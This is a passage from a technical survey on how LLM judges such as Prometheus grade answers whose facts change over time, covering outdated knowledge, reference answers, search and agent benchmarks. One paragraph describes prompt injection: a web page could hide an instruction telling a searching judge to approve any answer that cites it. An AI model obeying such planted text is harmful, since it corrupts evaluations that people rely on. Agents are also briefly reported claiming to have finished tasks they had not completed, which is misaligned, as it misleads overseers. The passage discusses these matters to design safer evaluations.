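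On questions about the past, a model can make the opposite mistake and apply a newer fact than it should. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, asked nine models to identify the provisions that applied to the facts of Chinese court cases from around the introduction of the Civil Code in 2021. All nine scored above 70% when the new code governed the case and below 25% when an older law did. Yet they were 88% to 100% accurate at telling whether a given provision came from the old law or the new one, so missing knowledge did not cause most of the failures. A judge that made the same mistake would mark down an agent that correctly gave the February 2024 price.

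A judge with the right facts and the right date can still misgrade an answer if its rubric doesn't require the answer to be current. For example, if the rubric requires only that a travel budget list and total every extra cost, a budget that does so with last year's prices earns a 5, even though the total is wrong.

FreshQA (Vu et al.) shows how much the grading criterion matters. It grades answers under a relaxed standard, which tolerates outdated details that don't significantly affect the main answer, and a strict one, which requires every claim to be accurate and up to date. The best overall accuracy was 46.4% under the relaxed standard and 32.0% under the strict one. But adding "Is the price current?" to a rubric won't help a judge that has only the old price, and could lead it to reject new prices it would otherwise have accepted.

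Asking the judge the question directly can help distinguish these causes. If it gives the old price even when the prompt includes today's date, it probably lacks the new one. If it gives the new price only when the prompt includes the date, the problem was that it assumed the wrong date. If it gives the new price but still passes an answer with the old one, the rubric is the first thing to check.

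### How the worse agent can win

Judges make more mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves. When the facts have changed since the judge was trained, those mistakes can also favour agents that answer from old training data, because they make the same errors as the judge. An agent that searches for the current answer contradicts the judge, which may then mark it wrong.

This worst-case example uses invented numbers. Of 100 questions, 70 have stable answers and 30 are time-dependent. The answers to 24 of the time-dependent questions have changed since the judge's training cutoff, and the other six have not. Agents A and B each get 56 of the stable questions right. Agent A searches and gets 27 of the time-dependent questions right, but gives old answers to the other three. Agent B doesn't search and gives the old answer to all 30. The judge grades the stable questions perfectly, but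 on the time-dependent ones it passes answers that match its old knowledge and fails the rest.

| Questions | Number | A: correct | A: passed by judge | B: correct | B: passed by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 70 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Time-dependent, unchanged | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Changed since the cutoff | 24 | 21 | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 83 | 65 | 62 | 86 |

Agent A is actually 21 points ahead, but the judge's scores put it 21 points behind. A developer who chose an agent by these scores would pick the one that doesn't search, and using them as a training reward would teach an agent to stop searching.

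The reversal depends on how consistently the judge sticks to the old facts. Let m be the share of changed questions on which it does so, and suppose it grades the others correctly. If the agents differ only on changed questions, and m is the same wherever they differ, then

reported lead = (1 − 2m) × true lead

At m = 1, agent A's 21-point lead becomes a 21-point deficit. At m = 0.5 the agents tie, and at m = 0.25 agent A leads by 10.5 points, half its true lead. If the judge recognised neither version and passed every fluent answer to the 30 time-dependent questions, both agents would score 86. The ranking reverses only if the judge accepts the old answer over the current one more than half the time, but even much weaker reliance on old facts hides part of the benefit of searching.

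The example also assumes that 80% of the time-dependent answers have changed, which is high. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks against current sources in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of these questions had outdated answers, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 28% for the newest benchmark, which was two years old. At that rate, about eight of the 30 answers would have changed. If agent A still gave three old answers and agent B gave only old ones, the true scores would be 83 and 78, and the judge would report 81 and 86. The ranking would still be reversed, but the gap would be only 5 points in both the true and the reported scores.

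### Why agreement figures can miss the problem

Researchers often remove questions whose answers change before they measure how well judges agree with humans. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built EVOUNA, a dataset of human verdicts for testing automatic graders. They removed questions whose answers change over time, such as "Who is the current US president?", and questions with badly faulty answer keys. This left 3,020 of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 1,938 of 2,000 from TriviaQA, a quiz collection. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 652 removed questions were time-dependent. The filter makes sense for a fixed dataset, because the human verdicts would otherwise go out of date, but a judge's score on EVOUNA therefore reveals little about how it handles changing facts.

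A few questions whose answers have changed barely lower a judge's overall agreement with the truth. The judge in the worked example agrees with the truth on only 76% of each agent's answers because it misgrades all 24 changed questions. If only two questions in 100 had changed, the same judge would reach 98% agreement while still misgrading every changed question.

A judge can agree closely with human raters because both rely on the same outdated fact. If the raters use an old answer key, they will fail an agent that gives the current answer, and a judge with outdated knowledge will agree with them. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave up-to-date answers that counted as wrong under the answer key on 17% to 24% of time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark.

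A judge can also agree well with people without responding much to the facts. Chen and colleagues tested whether judges keep their verdict after an edit that shouldn't affect it and change it after a small edit that should. Judges that scored at least 0.90 on keeping their verdicts averaged 0.945 on that measure but only 0.319 on changing them when they should. Replacing €165 with €180 is a small edit that should change the verdict if it turns a wrong answer into a right one.

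### The closest tests so far

Several studies that used model judges on time-dependent questions gave the judge something to check against. FreshQA's automatic grader receives the valid answers, and its verdicts matched people's about 96% of the time. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) included FreshQA among its five question sets and gave its judges reference answers, but its main tables of agreement with people cover only the other four. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) decided against model judges for its agent benchmark because some tasks use real-time data and a judge's knowledge is static.

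*BlindToChange (2026)* is an exception to the screening. It tests whether agents notice recent deaths and departures from office, all of which happened after the reported cutoffs of the models involved. One of the researchers labelled 800 responses using the judge's criteria, without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with the judge on 794. The judge had accepted half of these responses and rejected the other half, so the agreement doesn't come from passing everything. Evidently, a judge can grade answers about recent events well when the criteria make clear what a correct response looks like.

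None of this measures a trained judge working from memory. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives only a hypothetical example, in which a judge prefers an answer based on old World Health Organization guidance about COVID-19. For Prometheus, we have to infer the effect from how the model works. Its base models date from 2023 and its weights haven't changed since its release, so it can't have learned a price set in 2026. It is therefore likely to misgrade some current answers, but we don't know whether it would reject them or accept old and new prices alike.

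Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly easily by having Prometheus grade current and outdated answers to FreshQA's questions without reference answers. They would need to report the results separately for facts that changed before and after 2023, and repeat the test with today's date in the prompt and with a rubric that covers whether the answer is up to date.

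## Does giving the judge current information solve the problem?

Current information usually makes a judge more accurate about facts that have changed, but some errors remain because the judge may ignore the information or rely on it too much. A user can give the judge the date, an up-to-date reference answer, documents or a record of changes, or let it search the web. In one experiment, web search raised three general models' grading accuracy on FreshQA by 10 to 20 percentage points on average. In another, an incomplete record of changes made a leading model miss 22 of the 23 outdated citations it had identified without the record. Nearly all of this evidence comes from general models used as judges, not from Prometheus.

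### Stating the date

Including the current date in the prompt can help a judge that has learned the new price but scores answers as if the date were earlier. If the judge never learned the new price, the date can only indicate that the price it did learn may be out of date.

Adding a date can also change results that have nothing to do with time. Many services put the current date into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine open models with every date in 2024, changing only the date. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst dates.

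| Task | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| School mathematics | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Writing code | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

The researchers had checked that none of the multiple-choice questions depended on time. These figures overstate the effect on an ordinary day because they compare the two extremes of a year. For Llama 3.1 8B on a general-knowledge test, the standard deviation across dates was only 0.78% of its average accuracy, the same as from rewording the system prompt. No date was consistently better. A date moved two models' accuracy in the same direction about half the time, as expected by chance.

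The date affected Llama 3.1 8B's answers more when the model wrote out its reasoning first, because a small change in the opening words can alter everything after them. Prometheus writes a comment before its score, so it may be similarly sensitive, although the study tested question answering rather than grading.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the prompt, or fixing it and reporting it with the results. A judge of time-dependent answers needs a date, so fixing it is better. It should be the date the agent answered. If the agent reported a fare on 10 March and the judge regrades the answer in June, using the June date could make a correct answer look wrong. Users of commercial models should also check whether the model receives another date, since GPT-5.1 had access to the current date even when the user's prompt didn't contain it.

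### Supplying a fresh reference answer

A reference answer greatly improves grading on factual questions whose answers are stable. But when a fact has changed, an up-to-date reference contradicts what the judge learned in training. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, which covered about 3,450 questions from four datasets, judges sometimes graded by what they had learned in training instead of by a swapped reference.

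For a question about a goalkeeper, for example, the original reference was Gianluigi Buffon. A plausible swap replaced him with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, while a random swap used Joyce John II, who is not a footballer at all. The researchers kept only swaps that the judge considered wrong. They also wrote one answer to match each reference, which gave four cases per question:

| | Answer names Buffon | Answer names Lehmann |
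|---|---|---|
| Reference names Buffon | Should pass | Should fail |
| Reference names Lehmann | Should fail | Should pass |

The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy judges lost when given a swapped reference. SciQ is a set of science questions.

| Judge | FreshQA, plausible swap | FreshQA, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | SciQ, random swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.4 | 32.8 | 22.0 | 48.7 |
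| GPT-4.1 | 4.4 | 24.8 | 16.4 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4 | 26.2 | 13.2 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.7 | 28.4 | 19.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | none | 3.8 | 3.5 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The losses were largest on SciQ, probably because models are most confident about settled science. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't remove the weakness. This is true of size alone, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family. But GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B had much smaller losses than the others, so the choice of judge matters a lot.

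GPT-4o's errors were mostly failing answers it should have passed. With a plausible swap on FreshQA, it failed 20% of the answers that matched the new reference, but passed fewer than 1% of those that matched the original. If it behaved the same way with a real price change, it would sometimes fail an agent that had found the March fare, but would rarely pass one that reported the old fare.

The researchers tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table again shows points of accuracy lost.

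| Prompt | FreshQA, plausible swap | FreshQA, random swap | SciQ, random swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.4 | 32.8 | 48.7 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 7.4 | 21.5 | 34.1 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 9.2 | 28.4 | 49.2 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 2.1 | 35.0 | 66.2 |
| Reasoning, with a majority vote over several attempts | 1.9 | 39.6 | 65.4 |

When the reference was absurd, the judge was less accurate if it reasoned before giving its verdict. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. In one, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the judge wrote that the correct answer should be Shere Khan.

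With plausible swaps, which are closer to real changes, having the judge reason first removed about three-quarters of the loss on FreshQA. The wording of the grading prompt also mattered. GPT-4o lost 17.9 points instead of 8.4 when given a prompt from an earlier study. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples where the reference contradicts what the judge already learned, but did not test this.

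### Supplying documents or a record of changes

Someone who can't write a reference answer for every question may still have the relevant documents, or a list of what has changed and when. Shah and colleagues tested giving a judge each of these, using questions about internet standards, which are published as numbered documents called RFCs. The official index lists which RFC replaced which, so the researchers knew the right verdicts without needing people to grade the answers.

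They used 48 replacements and wrote questions of the form "As of this date, which document specifies this?" For example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821, a standard for sending email, in 2008. Each replacement came with four kinds of answer:

| Item | What the answer cites | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old document, at a date after its replacement | Wrong |
| Control | The new document, at the same date | Correct |
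| Date control | The old document, at a date before the new one existed | Correct |
| Decoy | A different old document, which a newer one amended but did not replace | Correct |

The date control detects judges that object to every old document, and the decoy detects those that object whenever a newer document on the same subject exists. The judges read the title, date and abstract of both the older and the newer document, after the researchers had removed any sentence that stated the replacement. The researchers counted a fault as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

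When the judges also had a correct line from the record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple lookup program would have caught all of them. The line also reduced false alarms. The judges wrongly flagged six to nine of the 48 decoys when they had only the documents, but once they had the line as well, three judges flagged none and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged four.

The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, because real records are often incomplete. For those 24 faults, the record line wrongly listed the old document as "in force". The judges still had both documents in the prompt.

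| Judge | Documents only | Record line: "in force" | Record line: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", labelled an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer faults with the incomplete record than with no record, and most of the missed answers passed without comment. The same thing happened when the researchers deleted a different random half, although 12 of the 24 faults were the same. The problem also occurs without a false statement. Given the true statement "No replacement recorded," the judges still missed most of the faults that they had caught with no record but missed with the incomplete one.

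A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches for three judges, but the false alarms returned too. Gemini wrongly flagged six decoys and GPT-5.5 eight, the same numbers as with the documents alone. The record was right about every decoy, so a judge that weighed both sources should have raised fewer false alarms. Shah and colleagues suggest that the judges instead switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents. Some of the false alarms are debatable, because a few decoys involve a new version of a protocol that a reader might reasonably prefer to cite.

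The judges may have detected more than they reported. In a later run, the researchers gave them the option to report that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, but GPT-5.5 and Gemma did so only two or three times and Claude never did. Trusting an official-looking record is also reasonable when nothing in the prompt suggests that it has gaps, so the record is part of the problem.

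These results cover only a few dozen documents. The task was also easier when the two documents looked alike, and a notice of new rail fares, for example, may look nothing like the page it replaces. Given only the documents, Claude caught 30 of the 33 faults where the titles were nearly identical, but only seven of the 15 where they differed. Gemma caught 29 of the 33 and two of the 15.

It is safer to have a program look up the record and have the judge read the documents without seeing the record. A person can then check any disagreements. A team can also delete some known changes from its record and see whether the judge still catches the answers those changes made outdated.

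Even with a complete, current document, a judge has to notice where the answer differs from it. Chen and colleagues tested this by making small changes to the wording of claims, rather than by using facts that had changed. They took scientific claims that fitted their evidence and edited them to claim too much. For example, "The method may improve performance in this basin" could become a claim about all basins, or a claim that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. The main test used 246 edits that at least two of three human readers agreed had made the claim go further.

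Seven judges often missed edits that overstated a claim. They changed their verdict in 44.5% of cases when an edit extended a claim to a neighbouring field, 37.9% when it removed a condition and 21.0% when it removed a hedge. All seven were better at noticing that a claim had become broader than that it had become more certain. Of the three edits, removing a condition is the most relevant to changing facts. If a fare page gives the price as €180 until the end of May and the agent reports only "€180", a judge with the page in its prompt could easily miss the omission.

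### Letting the judge search

A judge that searches for evidence needs nobody to supply it in advance. *SAGE* describes a judge that works in rounds. In each round, it:

1. writes a search query from the question and what it has found so far,
2. retrieves up to three short extracts from web pages,
3. summarises them, and
4. notes whether they support the answer, contradict it or leave the matter open.

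After three rounds, the judge reads all its notes and gives a verdict of true or false. The researchers tested this method on 300 questions from each of five datasets. On FreshQA, they compared the judges' verdicts with those of GPT-4, which had the reference answers. The table averages the results over answers from three models.

| Judge | Agreement without search | Agreement with search |
|---|---|---|
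| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72% | 82% |

This is good evidence that search helps with changing facts, though the judges were measured against another model's verdicts and are now old. The researchers compared the search-based judge with people only on two other datasets, which were not designed to test changing facts. On one of these, AmbigQA, GPT-4o mini's agreement with people (kappa) rose from 0.38 without search to 0.65 with a single search. Adding a summary and a check of the evidence raised it to 0.74, and three full rounds raised it to 0.91. A fourth round made the judge slightly worse, because the extra material was often repetitive or irrelevant.

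The search engine also mattered. On AmbigQA, the three-round judge had a kappa of 0.91 with one engine, 0.85 with a second and 0.70 with a third.

A verdict based on search can go out of date. One test question was "Where is EMNLP this year?" (EMNLP is a research conference). The judge found the right answer for 2025, Suzhou in China, but the 2026 conference is in Hungary. Anyone who stores such a verdict should also store the date and the retrieved evidence.

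The researchers examined 100 cases in which the judge disagreed with people. In 32, the judge had accurate evidence but misinterpreted it or reasoned badly. In 23, it misunderstood the question and searched for the wrong thing. The evidence was incomplete in 15 cases, and in 13 the judge relied on its own knowledge because the evidence was unclear. Better search results would therefore fix only some of the errors. The judge also cannot assess how reliable a source is, so several outdated pages that agree with each other could lead it to reject a current answer.

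Searching makes grading slower and more expensive. A three-round grading with GPT-4o mini took about 26 seconds, compared with under two seconds for an ordinary verdict. It cost about $4.30 per thousand answers, which is still far cheaper than human grading, and a program can grade many answers at once.

A better prompt may provide some of the benefit of tools. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) introduces a judge that chooses between two answers and can search the web or run code. The judge first decides which tools might help. For factual text, it splits each answer into separate claims and searches for each one. If no tool seems useful, it uses an ordinary judge instead.

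The researchers tested this on pairs of long factual answers, with errors added to one answer in each pair. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the better answer 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. With a more detailed prompt, which included an instruction to write its own answer first, it reached 78% without tools and 80% with them. People who chose a winner were right about 77% of the time. GPT-4o could probably recognise many of the added errors from memory. Search should help more than this comparison suggests with facts that changed after training, such as a fare, because a better prompt can't supply them.

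Results on other tasks were mixed. Running code raised accuracy on difficult programming problems from 38% to 72%, even with the detailed prompt. On simple programming problems, which the judges already handled well, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. On one set of hard mathematics problems, the detailed prompt without tools was more accurate than every version with tools. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of the tool-using judge's mistakes on general tasks. In nine, it chose the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the better answer was a refusal to help with something unsafe. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

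A broader comparison by You and colleagues found no general advantage for judges that use tools or several cooperating models. The best of them, TIR-Judge, which can run code, scored 83.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 73.9% for the best of three reasoning judges without tools. On the harder JudgeBench, TIR-Judge scored 66.7% and the best judge without tools 67.7%. The other four systems mostly did worse. Both benchmarks contain fixed pairs of answers and don't measure whether a judge can find current evidence, so their scores are a poor guide to how well judges handle changing facts.

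You et al. also warn about prompt injection, where text that a model reads contains instructions meant to control it. A web page could include a hidden instruction to approve any answer that cites it. A judge that searches therefore needs limits on what its tools can do, and a way to pass doubtful cases to a person.

Some judges save time and money by searching only when they lack evidence. That should work well when the judge detects the gap, but a judge that assigns high confidence to last year's fare may never look up the current one. A fixed rule that triggers a search is safer for questions that clearly depend on time.

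### What this means for Prometheus

None of these experiments tested Prometheus with information that contradicted its training. You et al. classify it as a judge that works only from the text it receives. It was trained to write a comment and a score, not to call a search engine, so another program would have to find the current facts and add them to its prompt.

Search results would fit most naturally in the reference answer, which the Prometheus format already requires. They would have to be rewritten as a complete answer that deserves a 5, such as "Buy the regional pass, which costs €180 as of 10 March, and a single ticket to the missing city." Whole fare pages would probably be too long. The rubric would also have to require current prices.

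Prometheus may follow such a reference fairly closely, since its training seems to have taught it to rely on one. But GPT-4 wrote the training references to be good answers, not to contradict the judge's memory, so Prometheus wasn't deliberately trained to handle conflicts between the two. Its size is also a concern, because *SAGE* reports a noticeable drop in performance with small judges such as Mistral 7B, which is about the size of the smaller Prometheus 2.

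If a general model is already searching for the facts, it can usually check them as well. It could check whether €180 is the current price, while Prometheus scores how clearly the answer explains the choice of pass. Prometheus would then need a rubric that covers only the explanation, so that its outdated information about the price is less likely to affect the score.

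## How do agent benchmarks grade answers that change?

Researchers who build agent benchmarks usually avoid relying on a judge model's memory for facts that change. Some write programs that look up the current answer, while others run a second agent at the same time and use its output as a reference. Others check the agent's record of tool calls, update an answer key by hand, or freeze the data so that the answer can't change. In published comparisons with human grading, graders agreed most with people when they had a current reference answer or very specific criteria.

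Four of the benchmarks below use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, such as a Google Maps search or a share price lookup.

### Looking up the current answer

Luo and colleagues built MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks that agents carry out with tools from 11 real servers. They object that a judge model's knowledge is static, and that it can hallucinate and favour certain writing styles, so they wrote 84 checking programs instead. Four check the format of the answer, 32 compare it with a fixed correct answer, and 48 fetch the correct answer at grading time.

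In one task, the user asks for the price on Booking.com of the cheapest direct economy flight from Singapore to Beijing in five days' time, excluding flights to Daxing airport. A stored price would soon be wrong, and the flight date depends on when the agent receives the task. A live check has to work out the date, repeat the search under the same conditions and compare the price it finds with the agent's answer.

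The published code for an investment task shows how such a comparison works. The agent has to return a date and the amount earned in two labelled fields. The program then:

1. rejects the answer if either field is missing,
2. rejects it if the date is not the expected one,
3. recalculates the earnings from Yahoo Finance data, and
4. rejects the answer if the agent's figure differs from its own by more than 0.5.

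A flight's price could change between the agent's search and the grading program's, so a correct answer could be marked wrong. A tolerance allows for small price changes but not for a cheap fare that has just sold out. Running the check immediately after the agent finishes reduces the risk.

Some of the programs test a condition instead of a value. If a driving route has to include a stop at a restaurant, the program looks up the agent's chosen stop on Google Maps and checks that it is a restaurant. Any restaurant passes, so a lookup can handle tasks with many good answers if a program can test the conditions. For instance, a program could check that a rail pass covers every city on a route, but not that the advice is easy to follow.

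The program also needs the answer in a fixed format. OpenAI's o3 passed only 73.5% of the format checks, and it sometimes copied the format instructions without doing the task. A user who wants three paragraphs about rail passes would also have to ask for the price in a separate field or have a model extract it from the text. GPT-5 passed 66% of the live checks and 62% of the checks against fixed answers, so the live checks were not especially hard to pass.

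Luo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the programs takes much more human work than using a model judge. Someone also has to repair a program whenever the service it depends on changes.

### Running a second agent at the same time

*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) stores a plan for each of its 101 tasks instead of an answer. A plan lists the tool calls to make, the inputs for each, and the code for processing the results. OpenAI's o3 drafted the plans, and the researchers revised them with help from a model. This took about 120 hours of expert time, or roughly 70 minutes per task. The researchers tested each task at least three times.

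At grading time, GPT-4.1 follows the plan while the agent being tested works on the same task without the plan. For the traveller's question, the plan might be to open both fare pages, add the seat fees and the ticket to the missing city, and write up the totals. If both agents ran in March, both would find the March price. A judge, again GPT-4.1, compares the two outputs and scores the tested agent's from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counts as success. The judge scores the tested agent's steps separately.

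The two agents may read a changing value a few minutes apart, so the judge's prompt allows small differences. Its example of an acceptable match is $118 and $120 for the same hotel room. The prompt also forbids excusing material differences as a matter of timing.

Experts scored six models on a sample of 30 tasks, following the same instructions as the judge. Their scores agreed closely with the judge's (weighted kappa above 0.85 for the results and above 0.78 for the steps). Using Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge changed the six models' success rates by at most two percentage points. The tasks have checkable answers, so the judge mostly had to ignore differences in format.

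Yin and colleagues don't describe what to do when a reference run fails. If the second agent skips a step or a service is down, the reference may be incomplete or wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues found that a plausible but wrong reference can be worse than none. A safer design would have a program confirm that every step of the plan returned a result before the judge sees the output. If a step failed, both agents should run again, because repeating only the reference run would give the two agents data from different times.

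A mistake in the plan is harder to detect, because it produces the same kind of wrong reference on every run. One task is to find the first five YouTube results for "AI-generated art tools", but the published plan uses the search term "AI art generator tutorial". An agent that used the wording in the task would probably find different videos and lose marks. The mismatch may only be a misprint. Checking that each step returned a result would not catch such an error.

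### Checking the agent's record of tool calls

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses no reference answers. Its judge reads the task, a list of key points, the agent's final answer, the record of its tool calls and the descriptions of the tools, then returns "success" or "failure". In one task, the agent must produce a PDF report on current reading trends on the Chinese service WeChat. The key points include summarising the trends, adding a word cloud and saving the file in a particular folder. The judge is also instructed to fail any agent that took information from its own memory instead of from a tool.

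A judge that works this way doesn't need today's fare. It can check whether the €180 in the answer appears on the page the agent opened, and it can accept different routes to the answer. But it can't detect from its input that the page itself is out of date. It also receives only the record of the agent's actions, not their effect on files or accounts.

The best judge, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with people on 78.95% of 190 runs by two Claude models. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1, among others, agreed with people only 60% to 70% of the time. Mo and colleagues conclude that the method is dependable with a suitable judge. But the success rates and accuracy scores they report for DeepSeek-V3 imply the following counts, which are less encouraging:

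| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, according to people | 116 | 14 | 130 |
| Failure, according to people | 26 | 34 | 60 |
| Total | 142 | 48 | 190 |

A program that passed every run would have agreed with people 68% of the time. The judge passed 43% of the runs that people had marked as failures, and its kappa was about 0.49.

Mo and colleagues examined the 40 disagreements. In 45% of them, the judge accepted the agent's false assumption that it had finished the task or had information it lacked. In one case, the agent created the requested file without getting the right information to put in it. The researchers suggest having the judge check the raw tool results for evidence of each key point separately.

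On Claude Sonnet 4's runs, a vote among ten judge models agreed with people less often than DeepSeek-V3 did alone (77.9% versus 81.1%). Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge lowered the agents' success rates by between 1 and 13 points but left their ranking almost unchanged.

The key points take little work to produce, because a model can extract them from the task. Most of the judges agreed with people more often when given these key points than when given human-written ones, although DeepSeek-V3 did better with the human-written ones.

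### Scoring effects instead of answers

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) grades agents without a fixed answer or a judge. An agent first completes a task using live services, and a model turns the record of that run into a list of effects that any correct solution should produce. An effect can be a successful call, with certain inputs, to one of several interchangeable tools, or a certain value appearing in a tool's result. The list can also include forbidden actions, such as deleting a file. A program checks each new run against the list, much as Flynt's GroundEval checks runs against a contract.

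One task is to compare the finances and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The effects the program checks for include fetching each company's quarterly earnings and a year of share prices, which the agent can get with either of two tools. Daily price changes don't affect the result, because the program checks only whether the agent fetched the prices.

The drawback is that the program barely checks the answer. In this task, the final message only has to contain certain words, such as "Apple" and "earnings". A rail agent that opened the right fare page but misquoted the price could pass such a check.

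To test every model under the same conditions, Kamiński and colleagues replay recorded tool results instead of calling the live services. An agent gets an error if it makes a call with no close match in the recording, so an agent that finds a new but valid way to do the task can fail.

The researchers also measured how much the live services had changed since the recordings. They repeated 246 recorded runs, in which 938 tool calls completed, and only 33% of the recorded results were still identical. Nearly all the other calls still worked but returned something different. Tools for software developers gave identical results 90% of the time, compared with 19% to 25% for searches of scholarly and government sources. A different result doesn't always mean a different answer, since a search engine may only have reordered its list. Even so, an answer key based on these services would need frequent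 checking.

People reviewed all 750 runs by one model, some of them more than once, giving 975 reviews. They confirmed 94.9% of the program's passes but would have passed half of the runs it failed. Overall, they agreed with the program 73.7% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.46. The higher chance-corrected figure in the paper's abstract, 0.76, measures how much the reviewers agreed with each other about whether the program was right.

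The program was too strict, whereas DeepSeek-V3 was too lenient in the tests by Mo and colleagues:

| Grader | Successful runs passed | Failed runs rejected | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues' judge | 89% | 57% | 0.49 |
| Kamiński and colleagues' program | 68% | 90% | 0.46 |

The tasks and agents differed, so the table doesn't show which method is better in general. Both methods' estimates of how often an agent succeeds need correcting with human labels. The program passed 53% of the reviewed runs, while people passed 74%.

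Kamiński and colleagues tested whether model judges could make the program less strict. Four judges reviewed 4,500 effects that the program had marked as missing, looking for evidence that the agent had achieved the same thing another way. Each judge overturned only 5% to 6% of these decisions, so adding a judge would probably not remove most of the strictness. The researchers left the judge switched off for all their reported results.

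### Updating the answer key or freezing the data

People keep FreshQA's answer key up to date, so its grader only has to compare each answer with the key. This is simple and accurate, but someone has to recheck the key for as long as the benchmark is in use. The maintainers should also keep dated copies, because an answer an agent gave in March has to be graded against the March version.

An answer key works best for short facts. For longer responses, specific criteria can serve a similar purpose, as they did in BlindToChange. Any team that uses a judge on recent events can check the judge as that study did, by having a person label equal numbers of passed and failed answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

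Researchers can also stop the answers from changing. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses copies of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six designs, most of them modelled on different eras of the web. The search box may be at the bottom of the page in one version and behind an icon in another. The articles and products stay the same, so a task has the same correct answer in all six versions and the answer key does not go out of date. This tests whether agents cope with changes in web design, but not whether they can find new facts.

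Simple checking programs are enough for this. Their verdicts matched those of a GPT-5.1 judge 99.87% of the time on runs by an agent that followed plans refined by people. But the judge rejected only 11 of that agent's 768 training runs, so a program that passed every run would have matched the judge about 98.6% of the time. The comparison also used a model's verdicts rather than people's.

When a benchmark freezes its data by copying a site, the correct answer is whatever the copy contains, even if the real site has since changed. A judge model with newer information could therefore mark a correct answer wrong unless it has the reference answer.

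### Which designs leave room for Prometheus?

No single design is cheap, exactly repeatable and suitable for open-ended answers.

| Source of the correct answer | Main work for people | Can others repeat the test exactly? | Suitability for open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program looks it up | Writing and repairing programs | No, live data change | Only the parts a program can test |
| A second agent follows a plan | Writing and testing a plan per task | No, live data change | Good, as the judge compares two full answers |
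| The agent's own tool record | Little, as a model can write the key points | No, live data change | Fair, but the judge may be lenient |
| Effects from a recorded run | Running and checking the pipeline | Yes, with stored results | Poor, as the program hardly reads the answer |
| A key that people update | Rechecking the questions | Only with dated copies of the key and sources | Best for short facts |
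| Frozen data | Copying websites and writing tasks | Yes | Depends on the grader |

A team using the live designs can save an agent's outputs and regrade them later, but it can't test a new agent on the data from that day.

The second-agent design suits Prometheus best because it provides the complete, current reference answer that the Prometheus format requires. The judge in LiveMCP-101 also already compares answers with a reference and scores them from 1 to 5. The two answers and the rubric would have to fit into about 3,000 words, which rules out long reports. The high agreement with experts came from general models, so a team would first have to test Prometheus on a sample from the team's own work.

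Prometheus could also grade against an updated answer key if someone expanded each short answer into a full reference answer. Prometheus is poorly suited to reading tool records, which are often too long for it, and it did badly on the tool-calling plans in AgentJudgeBench.

When a program checks the facts or the agent's actions, Prometheus could still score the writing. This would be useful in effect-based scoring, where a run can pass even if the final message is confusing. Prometheus's score would not show whether the agent had quoted the right price, so the program would also have to compare the figures in the message with the tool results.
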